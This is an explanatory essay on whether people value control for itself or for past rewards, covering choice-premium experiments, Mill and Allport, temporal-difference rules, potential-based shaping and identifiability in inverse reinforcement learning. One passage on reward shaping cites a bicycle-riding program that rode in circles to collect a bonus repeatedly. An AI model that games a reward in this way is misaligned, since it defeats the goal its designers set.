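# Telling whether control is valued for itself or for the rewards it has brought

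## What it means to value control for its own sake

People and many other animals prefer situations in which they can affect what happens, often even when control earns them nothing extra. Psychologists study this preference with gambling games. For example, a casino might have two rooms, each with two slot machines that drop coloured tokens worth money. In one room the player picks the machine on every round, and in the other a computer alternates between the machines. Both rooms pay the same on average, but most people choose the room where they can pick. *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) reports experiments of this kind. *Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) describes the preference as well established in healthy adults, provided that the machines differ in which tokens they drop.

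The extra worth of the pick-your-own room is its *choice premium*, which is how much more a player values a *free-choice* situation, in which she picks the option, than a *forced-choice* one with the same payoffs, in which the computer picks for her. The premium is easy to observe but hard to explain. The player may simply enjoy picking. Picking may have brought rewards so often in the past that she chooses it without considering whether it does so here. Or she may have worked out that being able to switch machines could be useful later.

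### Reward and value in the two rooms

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how a learner improves its behaviour from rewards, has exact terms for these possibilities. *Reward* is the signal that the learner receives at a given moment and learns from, which here is the money on the token as it drops. *Value* is the total future reward that the learner expects from its current position. A player at the door has received nothing yet, but each room already has a value for her. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024), a philosophical paper on where values are located in such a learner, gives the example of ordering an ice cream, which has high value but brings almost no reward until the ice cream arrives.

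A player can value a room with little computation by keeping a running estimate of the reward from visiting it. She raises the estimate when a visit brings more reward than she expected and lowers it when a visit brings less. This is *model-free learning* (the learner keeps no model of how the machines work), and the stored estimate is a *cached value*. On her next visit, she chooses the room with the higher cached value, which doesn't record why it is high.

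She could instead work out the value on the spot. In Mistry and Liljeholm's account, she would recall how likely each machine is to drop each token, multiply that by what the token is worth to her now, add up the results and compare. This *planned value* takes effort to work out, but it changes as soon as her beliefs or wants change. In their example, one outcome is food and another is water. A person who has just eaten a large meal with nothing to drink wants the water, but some hours later she wants the food. Somebody who foresees this has a reason to prefer the room where she can switch, even if food and water are worth the same to her today.

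*Intrinsic reward* is extra reward that comes from control itself each time it is present, whatever token follows. If picking works like this, the pick-your-own room does give more reward, but the extra reward does not come from tokens.

### Choice, effect and options

Control means being able to change what happens by acting differently, which takes more than having a choice. Giovanni and Liljeholm separate choice from control with a pair of rooms. In one, the player picks freely between machines with identical odds, so her pick makes no difference. In the other, the odds differ but the computer picks for her, so she cannot use the difference. She has control only when she can pick freely between machines with different odds. The size of the difference in odds is called the machines' *instrumental divergence*.

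Mistry and Liljeholm's first experiment varied only the odds. Twenty-four students chose between rooms and then played six rounds in the room they had chosen, always picking the machine themselves. In one kind of room, both machines dropped the same colours with the same odds, say blue 70% of the time and green 30%. In the other kind, one machine had those odds and the other dropped red 70% of the time and green 30%. When both rooms had the same expected payoff, the students favoured the room whose machines differed. A liking for free choice cannot explain this, since both rooms offered it. But the favoured room could yield three colours and the other only two, so the students may have been drawn to variety. To address this possibility, the experimenters added a condition to their second experiment in which the computer picked the machine.

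Having many options is different from having control. A player choosing among twenty machines with identical odds has twenty options but no control. People also don't always want more options. In *Born to Choose*, Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) describe a study in which shoppers offered six jams were more likely to buy one than shoppers offered 24 or 30, and liked their choice more. They also cite a survey of 823 people about healthcare, in which 95.6% rated having choices as extremely important but only 30.3% gave that rating to making them.

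Experiments that ask people how much control they feel face a further complication. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats the opportunity to choose, the link between action and outcome, and how often things go well as separate sources of that feeling. On this account, a player on a winning streak may feel in control of a machine even when nothing she does affects the outcome.

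### From Mill to a need for control

The idea that a means can become an end is much older than reinforcement learning. John Stuart Mill's main example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) was money. He argued that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles and is valued only for what it buys, yet people come to want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill attributed this to association, with possessing money becoming pleasant because money has so often led to pleasant things.

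Mill thought that power brings some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural, but that its strongest attraction is the "immense aid" it gives to our other wishes. In his view, its association with all those wishes makes the direct desire for power so intense. Power over people differs from control over slot machines, but the same distinction between unlearned and learned pleasure applies to both. Mill judged the learned pleasure of power to be the larger one, though he had only his observations of himself and others to go on.

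Mill claimed that people desire only pleasure, and he explained the miser's desire for money by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore objected, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica*, that wanting money for itself contradicts Mill's claim. They disagree about what counts as happiness, but whichever of them is right, experience can leave a person wanting power that no longer gets him anything. Mill also noticed that people may keep doing something from habit after they have stopped desiring it, which is closer to a cached value than to a pleasure.

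The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) generalized the observation in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, arguing that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then operate independently of them. The remaining bond is "historical, not functional", like that between a tree and the seed that no longer feeds it. In one example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker.

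Allport's evidence is uneven. He cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and performed it when full, and rats that kept to a long path "for a time" after they had learned a short one. A cached value that updates slowly would produce both results. He uses the sailor to support the stronger claim that some motives never fade, but the sailor is an anecdote, and nobody checked whether the sea still gave him pleasure. William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to instincts, asked why walking and dressing do not become passions if practice alone can create a drive. Allport replied that only unfinished skills drive people, so a craft can become a passion because the craftsman never perfects it, while walking does not because people master it. If he was right, control is a good candidate for an autonomous motive, since nobody ever has all of it.

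In *Motivation reconsidered*, Robert White (1959) proposed *effectance motivation*, which Ly and colleagues define as a fundamental drive to influence the environment through one's own actions. On this view, the wish to have an effect does not derive from bodily drives such as hunger. The dominant theory of the time traced behaviour to the reduction of those drives and, as Deci and Ryan (2000) recount, did not explain curious exploration or vigorous play well. Deci and Ryan also note that Henry Murray, writing in 1938, regarded psychological needs as mostly acquired rather than innate.

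Leotti and colleagues take the boldest version of White's view. They argue that the desire for control is innate, that it evolved because control helps survival, and that choosing satisfies it much as eating satisfies hunger. Pigeons, monkeys and people all prefer an option that leads to a second choice over one that does not, even when both have the same expected value and the second choice takes effort. Choosing also engages the striatum, a brain region that responds to reward.

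Neither finding settles where the preference comes from. Equal payoffs inside an experiment don't rule out that an animal learned the preference beforehand, and an adult human has had decades of choosing in which to learn it. Some researchers think this history explains the whole premium. Leotti and colleagues describe the striatum as involved in implicit learning as well as in reward. The caption to their diagram describes how the preference could be learned: when a chosen action leads to reward, the opportunity for choice "is also reinforced". Their questions for future research include the one at issue here, whether the mere act of choosing is rewarding independently of its consequences.

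### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Much of this disagreement arises because "intrinsic" has two meanings. Researchers who call the value of control intrinsic may mean that it is *unlearned*, so that control is rewarding without past experience having made it so, as the taste of sugar presumably is. Or they may mean that the motive to seek control is *autonomous* in Allport's sense, so that it no longer depends on the purpose it once served.

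An innate intrinsic reward is both unlearned and autonomous. It has an evolutionary purpose, but the animal need not pursue that purpose. A planned value is not autonomous, because the player wants to pick only as long as she expects picking to be useful, and it rests on beliefs that she has mostly learned. A cached value is learned entirely from rewards that control brought in the past, yet it is autonomous at the moment of choice, because the player at the door acts on the stored value without checking whether picking is still useful. So "intrinsic" and "learned from reward" are not strict opposites, and researchers who agree about what motivates the player can still disagree about whether to call it intrinsic.

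The two meanings are easy to confuse. Mistry and Liljeholm reason that because wants keep changing, flexible control is essential for getting the most reward, and that control may therefore have intrinsic value "as such". But their premise is that control is useful, which would explain equally well why a reward for control evolved, why a lifetime of learning left a cached value for it, and why a sensible planner picks the room with more control today. Giovanni and Liljeholm fit a model in which control adds a bonus to the money that a room has paid so far, and they call the bonus intrinsic motivation. The bonus captures any liking for control that the money in the game does not explain, including one that the participant acquired elsewhere.

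Both explanations can be true at once. Ly and colleagues combine them in a scheme where choice has an inherent appeal, and the learning signals that accompany good outcomes after one's own actions then strengthen the preference for it. A player's premium might be part innate reward and part cached value, in unknown proportions.

### Where a learner keeps its values

Aronowitz asks, more generally, where in a reinforcement learner one should look for what it values. The obvious candidates are reward and the *Q-value*, the predicted value of taking a given action in a given situation. She matches reward with intrinsic value and the Q-value with instrumental value, but says the match is loose. The cached value of control shows why the match has to be loose. It is instrumental in origin, because it is a forecast of reward, but the learner stores the forecast without the reasons for it.

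Aronowitz argues that both candidates together still leave something out. Before a learner can assign a number to anything, it has to divide the world into situations and options, and that division can preserve old values. For example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which leads to different meals than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and in a sense still holds the old value, whereas most people would say that her values have changed and her habits of thought lag behind.

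Someone who once valued control might likewise keep sorting situations by who gets to choose, even if neither kind brings extra reward and the person assigns neither a higher value. This is speculative. Aronowitz supports her thesis with research on how people divide experience into events, but says she knows of no study testing whether people's past values survive in how they divide things now. The slot-machine rooms could not test this, because Giovanni and Liljeholm label them "self-play" and "auto-play", which gives every player the division in advance.

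### What happens when control stops paying

The explanations predict different behavior once the payoffs change. Suppose that picking the machine used to earn the player more, and that the casino then permanently sets every token to the same price and announces it. If her preference was a planned value, it should vanish as soon as she believes the announcement, unless she sees some other use for picking. If it was a cached value, the announcement alone should not change it. The preference should instead fade over repeated visits as the room keeps paying less than the stored value predicts, a process psychologists call *extinction*. If picking delivers an intrinsic reward, the preference should settle at whatever that reward is worth and stay there, since each pick still delivers it.

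The last two are hard to tell apart in a short experiment. A cached value that took decades to build may barely change in an hour, and if control still brings a player rewards outside the experiment, those rewards may restore the value between sessions. A learner that has stopped learning would keep its cached value indefinitely, and its preference for control would look just like one that had never depended on reward.

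## Writing the rival explanations as learning rules

To tell a fading cached value from a lasting intrinsic reward, an experimenter needs to know how fast the cached value should fade. Suppose, for example, that both rooms of the casino contain the same two machines. One always drops a blue token worth $1, and the other always drops a red token worth $0.20. In one room the player picks the machine herself and soon earns $1 on every visit. In the other room the computer alternates between the machines, so she earns $0.60 on average. Picking earns her an extra $0.40 per visit, so a player who cares only about money will learn a choice premium of that size.

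The casino then makes both tokens worth $0.60. The player who picks still controls which colour drops, but that control no longer earns her any extra money.

### Planned value

A planner works out what each room is worth from her beliefs. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the standard formula for the value Q of taking an action a in a situation s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [r(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

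The sum runs over every situation s′ that could follow. T is the probability that the action leads to s′, and r is the reward for arriving there. The last term adds the value of the best action available from then on, multiplied by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the forced-choice room, the average value over the computer's picks replaces the value of the best action.

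A planner who believes the announcement sets r to $0.60 for both tokens. The rooms are then worth the same to her, so her premium falls from 0.40 to zero before she plays another round. It falls less if she expects prices to change again. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the casino will bring back the old prices just after she enters a room, picking would earn her an extra $0.40 half the time, so her planned premium is 0.20. Mistry and Liljeholm gave their students reason to expect such changes, since they changed the tokens' prices every four blocks on average, always after the student had committed to a room.

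In an unfamiliar casino, a planner has to guess whether picking will earn more. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) suggest that people keep a rough estimate of how controllable their surroundings are. One measure of this is how much better the best action is than a typical one, a difference of $0.40 in the casino before the repricing. Their proposal concerns how hard to think about a decision, but the same estimate could also guide the choice of a room. Somebody who has often gained from choosing carefully would then expect to gain from it in the unfamiliar casino too, though a convincing announcement could still change that expectation.

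### Cached value and intrinsic reward

A model-free learner does without these beliefs. In *temporal-difference learning*, a standard form of model-free learning, she updates the stored value V of a room after each visit:

V(room) ← V(room) + α × [r + b + γV(next) − V(room)]

Here r is the money she received and V(next) is the stored value of the next situation. The bonus b is the reward from control itself, so it is zero in the forced-choice room. The whole bracket is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the visit brought and what she expected. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap she closes on each visit.

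On the cached-value explanation, b is zero in both rooms, and the premium comes entirely from the money that picking used to earn. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) explains why an announcement can't correct the premium. V is a single total, and the learner doesn't store how it breaks down, so she can't subtract the part that came from the old prices. She can lower V only by going back and getting less than she expected.

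On the intrinsic-reward explanation, b is above zero in the free-choice room. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) fitted a rule of this type to the choices of people who could either pick one of two pictures themselves or accept the computer's pick. In the first experiment, 41 of the 58 participants preferred to pick, and for 33 of those 41 the best-fitting model included a bonus. The bonus also fitted better than a fixed bias towards the free option, which would affect choices without entering the stored values. But every model started the free and forced options at the same stored value, so the result doesn't count against the idea that people brought a premium for the free option with them from outside the experiment.

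The bonus could depend on picking or on control. Munuera and colleagues add the same amount to every reward that follows a free choice, and they allow the amount to be negative for people who would rather not choose. Liljeholm instead describes a model that treats instrumental divergence as a reward, so that the bonus grows with the difference between the machines:

ID = ½ Σ T₁ log(T₁/T\*) + ½ Σ T₂ log(T₂/T\*)

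T₁ and T₂ are the two machines' probabilities of dropping each colour, T\* is their average, and the sums run over the colours. With logarithms to base 2, the casino's machines have a divergence of 1 bit, because each always drops its own colour. Mistry and Liljeholm's machines, which shared one colour 30% of the time, have a divergence of 0.7 bits, and identical machines have a divergence of zero. The two kinds of bonus therefore differ when the machines are identical. Repricing the tokens changes neither bonus, because the formula depends only on the colour probabilities.

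A premium can also arise when the learning rule has no bonus for choice and choosing has not earned more in the past. Some learning rules value a room by the highest estimate among its machines. Suppose both machines are really worth $0.60, but the player's estimates are still noisy, at $0.70 and $0.50. She values the free-choice room at $0.70. If the computer always plays one particular machine in the forced-choice room, she values that room by a single estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high. Munuera and colleagues point out that this bias should disappear when one option always pays and the other never does.

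### How the premium changes with experience

Call the choice premium d, so that d = V(free) − V(forced). Suppose that both rooms now pay the same, that the same situation follows each of them, and that the player visits each room once. V(free) changes by α(r + b − V(free)), leaving out the shared value of what comes next, and V(forced) changes by α(r − V(forced)). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the money and leaves

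change in d = α(b − d)

Each pair of visits closes a fraction α of the gap between the premium and the bonus. After n visits to each room, the premium is b + (d₀ − b)(1 − α)ⁿ, where d₀ is the premium at the start. If payoffs vary by chance, this formula gives the average premium.

With α = 0.1, the premium develops as follows:

| Visits to each room | Cached value only (d₀ = 0.4, b = 0) | Intrinsic reward only (d₀ = 0, b = 0.2) | Both (d₀ = 0.4, b = 0.2) |
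|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| 22 | 0.039 | 0.180 | 0.220 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.201 |

A single measurement at the tenth visit would find a premium of 0.139 in a player with only a cached value and 0.130 in a player with only an intrinsic reward, which are too close for any realistic experiment to separate. By the twenty-second visit, the cached-value player's premium has nearly gone and the intrinsic-reward player's is close to its ceiling. A player with both starts out like the cached-value player and ends up like the intrinsic-reward player, because only the part of her premium above a plateau of 0.2 fades.

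These predictions depend on the learning rate, α. With α = 0.001, a purely cached premium of 0.4 is still 0.327 after 200 visits and takes about 693 visits to halve. A flat preference over a single session is therefore weak evidence for an intrinsic reward. A rate this low is plausible. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* presents updating with a constant α as suitable for changing environments. A learner who instead weights all past visits equally has a learning rate of one over the number of visits, which is 0.001 after a thousand visits, and most adults have made far more than a thousand choices.

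The brain seems to store some values that change slowly alongside others that change quickly. *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail* (Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka, 2014) reports that in monkeys, neurons at one end of the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, learn the values of objects quickly and flexibly, while neurons at the other end learn them slowly and retain them. *Ecological Origins of Object Salience* reports that the slow circuit holds values for more than 100 days and for more than 300 objects. These are values of pictures, though, not of opportunities to choose. And a memory that survives months of disuse might still change quickly once the object stops bringing rewards.

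In Munuera and colleagues' data, the preference for picking stayed level through at least 48 test trials in blocks where the best picture paid 75% or 100% of the time. If those trials had split evenly, a cached premium of 0.4 would have dropped to 0.032 with α = 0.1, but only to 0.39 with α = 0.001. The level preference is therefore evidence against a cache that fades quickly, but not against one that fades slowly. In blocks where every picture paid half the time, the preference rose. It would also rise in a player learning about an intrinsic reward, but Munuera and colleagues suspect that people were still working out the payoffs.

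The rule also assumes that the player visits both rooms equally often. Suppose the casino reprices both tokens at $1 instead of $0.60. The player's stored value for the free-choice room is now correct, but her stored value of $0.60 for the forced-choice room is too low. If she always enters the room with the higher stored value, she never returns to the forced-choice room to find out that it has improved. Her premium of $0.40 then lasts indefinitely, even with a fast learning rate and no intrinsic reward. Experimenters can prevent this by sending people into both rooms equally often, as Munuera and colleagues did in a training phase before each test.

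### What each explanation predicts

Five situations bring out the differences, assuming in the first four that the subject has visited both rooms before:

| Situation | Planned value | Cached value | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control becomes useless and the subject knows it | Premium vanishes at once, unless she expects control to be useful later | Premium stays at first, then fades with further visits | Premium settles at b |
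| The outcomes lose their worth, and the subject chooses again before receiving any | Premium vanishes | Premium stays | Premium stays |
| Free and forced choice pay the same for a long time | Premium is zero once she has learned this | Premium fades to zero, at a pace set by α | Premium moves to b and stays there |
| Choosing used to pay less than not choosing, and now both pay the same | Premium is zero once she has learned this | Premium starts below zero and rises to zero | Premium starts below zero and rises to b |
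| The setting is new | Premium appears at once if she expects control to be useful | Premium appears only if the setting resembles one where control paid, then fades | Premium grows from zero to b, or appears at once if she recognizes the chance to control |

A reversed past helps tell the explanations apart because they predict different signs for the premium. Suppose picking used to cost a player $0.40 a visit and control gives her an intrinsic reward of 0.2. Her premium starts at 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so she avoids the free-choice room. Once the payoffs are equal, with α = 0.1, her premium rises to 0.061 after ten visits to each room and 0.161 after 22. Without the intrinsic reward, it would start at −0.4 and never rise above zero.

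The last row is less clear-cut because the explanations differ in two respects. Planned and cached value are ways of computing a value, whereas intrinsic reward is a source of reward that either kind of learner can have. A planner who enjoys control can add b to the money in her formula and prefer a new room that lets her pick, even before trying it. A model-free learner who enjoys control has to try the room first, unless it resembles others she has tried. An immediate preference in a new setting is therefore compatible with all the explanations, and what happens over the following visits matters more.

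### What devaluation can separate

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) summarizes the rat experiments that provide the standard test for planning. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food. She then makes the food worthless to the rat, by feeding it its fill or by pairing the food with illness, and returns it to the lever. Pressing delivers nothing during the test, because if it delivered the devalued food, the rat could learn from prediction errors that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and a cached value would fall even without planning.

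A rat that plans foresees the unwanted food and presses much less, whereas one that acts on a cached value keeps pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to change that value. Rats mostly stop pressing after moderate training but continue after extensive training with a single lever. Damage to one part of the striatum makes heavily trained rats plan again, and damage to part of the prefrontal cortex stops moderately trained rats from planning. The two ways of valuing an action therefore appear to rely on different circuits.

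To run the same test in the casino, an experimenter would make the tokens worthless and then have the player choose a room before she sees any more of them. If she still prefers the free-choice room, she isn't planning to earn tokens. But her premium could still come from a cached value, which no disappointing visit has lowered since the change, or from an intrinsic reward, which never depended on the tokens. To separate these two by devaluation, the experimenter would have to devalue control itself, perhaps by making people choose until they are sick of choosing. Even then, a model-free learner who used to enjoy choosing would go to the free-choice room once more before finding out that she no longer enjoyed it.

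The rat results also make it hard to guess whether people in the casino would plan. Extensively trained rats go on planning if two different actions earn two different foods, and a room with control offers that sort of choice. Yet rats rely more on cached values for actions that are further from the reward. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. Once they were full, they went on pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Daw and colleagues explain this by the errors that build up with each step of planning, which a cached value avoids. Choosing a room is more like pressing the lever, and choosing a machine is more like pulling the chain. A player might therefore choose a room by its cached value and then plan which machine to play.

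Behaviour that survives devaluation can also come from repetition, without a cached value or an intrinsic reward. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reproduces such behaviour with a model in which past choices of an option raise the starting preference for it. A player could keep entering the free-choice room because she has entered it often, and each new entry would strengthen the habit. Similarly, a drop in responding after a big meal does not prove that the animal worked out the consequences. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* discusses cases in which a change in an animal's bodily state altered the value of a learned signal before the animal could relearn it.

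### Why fading is not decisive

If devaluation can't separate a cached value from an intrinsic reward, extinction seems like the natural next test. *Dopaminergic reward system*, a short review, describes an established habit as largely autonomous until repeated unrewarded experience extinguishes it.

The rule above holds b constant, but many pleasures wear off with repetition. Suppose a player has no premium cached from past rewards, and her intrinsic reward starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 5% with each visit. If her premium also starts at 0.4 and α = 0.1, it falls to 0.219 after 22 visits and 0.059 after 50. A purely cached premium with α = 0.027 would also fall to 0.219 after 22 visits. The curves differ slightly in shape because the fading reward keeps the premium higher at first (0.340 against 0.304 after ten visits), but people's choices are too noisy for most experiments to detect the difference.

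Curiosity could produce the same decline. Munuera and colleagues note that a person who picks to find out what the options do should lose interest once there is nothing left to discover.

Testing again after a pause might help to show whether control has temporarily lost its appeal as a reward or its cached value has been corrected. Someone who is tired of choosing may enjoy it again next week, but under the simple rule a cached value that has fallen to zero stays there until control brings rewards again. Animals complicate this test, because after a rest they often resume an extinguished response even though they have received no reward in the meantime. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery, and the simple rule does not predict it.

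## What choices alone cannot reveal

A longer experiment with more participants would reduce the noise that makes the explanations hard to distinguish, but it would not fully solve the problem, because some learners receive different rewards and store different values yet always make the same choices. Reinforcement learning theory identifies these learners exactly and shows what an experimenter has to change to tell them apart.

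### A bonus with a repayment

Engineers often guide a learning system by adding extra rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can backfire. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) describe a bicycle-riding program whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point because it could collect the bonus again on every lap.

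Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the bonus adds the potential of the place the learner enters, discounted by γ, and subtracts the potential of the place it leaves. Over a whole route these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s), where s is the learner's starting position. This term is the same whichever action the learner takes there, so the bonus can't change which action is best.

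The γ in the bonus must be the learner's own discount, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes. If a game ends, its final position must also have a potential of zero, or the learner finishes with a bonus that no later step cancels. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy look best.

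### Two learners on a small map

That result concerns the best policy, which a learner may take a long time to find. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), looked at the choices along the way. He studied *Q-learning*, a model-free method that updates a stored Q-value after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the bonus F on every step with one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to the stored value of every action in s. He proved that if the two have the same experiences, they make the same updates. Their stored values for every action in s always differ by the same amount, Φ(s), so they choose each action with the same probability.

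Suppose, for example, that a learner starts each round on a small map by entering either a hub or a corridor. The hub has two exits, one to a red room and one to a blue room, while the corridor has a single exit to a grey room. Entering any of the rooms ends the round. The hub therefore offers control, but this control brings no reward because there are no rewards anywhere on the map.

In this example, Φ(hub) = 0.4, every other potential is zero, α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The bonus learner starts with all its stored values at zero. It gains 0.4 whenever it enters the hub and loses 0.4 whenever it leaves. The stored-value learner receives no reward, but it starts with a value of 0.4 for each of the hub's exits, which it could have learned earlier, when the red and blue rooms gave a reward of 0.4.

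| Step | Prediction error in both learners | Bonus learner's new value for the step | Stored-value learner's new value for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the hub | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leave by the red exit | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Enter the hub again | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave by the blue exit | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Enter the hub a third time | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the first step, the bonus learner receives an unexpected reward of 0.4. The stored-value learner receives nothing, but it reaches a place from which it predicts a reward of 0.4, so its prediction error is the same. On leaving, the bonus learner loses 0.4, while for the stored-value learner the red room yields 0.4 less than predicted. On the second visit, both learners favour the blue exit because each now assigns the red exit a value 0.2 lower.

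Both learners value the corridor at zero, so after one visit they prefer the hub. The preference peaks at 0.3 and then fades to zero. In the casino, a fading premium was evidence of a cached value. Here the bonus learner's preference fades in the same way, although the learner still receives a reward each time it enters the hub.

Recording prediction errors in the brain would not help, since both learners have the same errors in the table. An experimenter would need a separate measure of reward or of stored value.

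### Where the equivalence stops

Most people who call control intrinsically rewarding mean a fixed bonus that the subject keeps, not one it gives back on leaving. If the learner gained 0.4 on each entry and lost nothing on leaving, its value for entering the hub would be 0.2 after one visit and 0.3 after two, just as in the table. After the third visit it would be 0.35 rather than 0.25, and it would keep rising towards 0.4. A fixed bonus is therefore detectable in principle, unless the subject collects it equally often on every available route.

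A person could conceivably experience a repaid reward for control. She might enjoy having several options open, then feel an equal loss when she takes one and the others close. This is speculation, but her choices on this map would look like those of someone with a fading cached value.

The equivalence also requires that the learner's choices depend only on the differences between the stored values of its actions. Wiewiora calls such policies *advantage-based*. Examples are always taking the highest-valued action and choosing higher-valued actions more often. Other behaviour can depend on the values themselves. After the steps in the table, the bonus learner values both exits at −0.2 and the stored-value learner values them at 0.2. If subjects move faster when they expect more, the two learners would leave the hub at different speeds even though they chose the same exits.

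Where the learner stores the old value also matters. A potential raises the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, so it cannot reproduce the choices of a learner that already values entering the hub above entering the corridor. The casino player's cached premium also raises one action above another, so she would show her preference on her first choice, whereas both learners on the map are indifferent until they have visited the hub.

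*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for the equivalence as unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples. This matters less for an experimenter, because the two learners choose with the same probabilities at every step and so have the same experiences equally often over many runs. A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes a separate stored value for each action in each situation, whereas people and animals generalise from one situation to another. Wiewiora left learners without such separate values to future work.

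### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Suppose that years later a player still values the hub 0.4 more than the corridor and likes the hub's two exits equally. Something on that route must still be rewarding her, but it need not be control. She might get a reward of 0.4 from entering the hub, or nothing from the hub and 0.4 from whichever coloured room she enters next. Subtracting 0.4 on entering the hub and adding it back on leaving turns the first set of rewards into the second. This is potential-based shaping with Φ(hub) = −0.4, so we cannot tell the two apart from her choices on this map, however many rounds she plays.

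Her choices also could not show whether she enjoys the hub or dislikes the corridor, because a reward of 0.4 for entering the hub and a penalty of 0.4 for entering the corridor produce the same preference.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, have worked out how general the problem is. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell considered a subject who always acts optimally. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem, a set of rewards R fits the subject's behaviour exactly when, for every action a,

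(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P\* contains the probabilities of moving between places under the observed behaviour, and Pₐ contains those for taking action a instead. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R gives the value of each place to a subject who keeps behaving as observed. The condition therefore holds when no other action leads to more valuable places on average. Many sets of rewards satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere, because a subject who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any action.

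Noisy choices reveal more, because the frequency of a choice shows how strong a preference is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed a subject who chooses better actions more often, with a known amount of noise λ. Even if an observer knows every choice probability π(a|s), she can assign any value v(s) she likes to each situation, and exactly one set of rewards will then fit:

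f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

Choices alone cannot determine the rewards because there are more unknown rewards than independent choice probabilities. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers undetermined. On the map, one of these is the value of being in the hub. The higher an observer guesses this value to be, the more of the reward they will attribute to the rooms beyond the hub rather than to the hub itself.

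*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reached the same conclusion for two common models of noisy choice and found a further ambiguity. If an action can have several outcomes, choices reveal only the average reward across them. If a player prefers a slot machine that drops blue and red equally often, her choice cannot show which colour she enjoys.

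Later work has not removed the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the problem is not specific to any method, because no estimator can use behaviour alone to distinguish two sets of rewards that produce the same distribution of behaviour.

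Some researchers narrow the possibilities by adding assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that rewards are sparse (mostly zero) or have a simple overall structure. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit. Such rules are useful to an engineer who needs a workable reward, but they can mislead a psychologist. On the map, assuming sparsity favours one reward for entering the hub over two rewards for the coloured rooms, so it would favour an intrinsic reward for control even though her choices fit both explanations equally well.

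The experimenter could learn more by asking the player to compare entering the hub with entering the corridor, supposing that nothing came afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between fragments of a route, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible step. Their proof assumes that she judges each fragment only by the rewards within it. She might find it hard to ignore the rooms that usually follow, especially if she has stored one total value for going to the hub.

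### Changing the map

The ambiguity comes from observing choices in a single environment, which an experimenter can often change. Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls so that the shortest path no longer passes y can show which is true. In another layout, the agent reveals how much it values each square by stopping at y when x is too far away.

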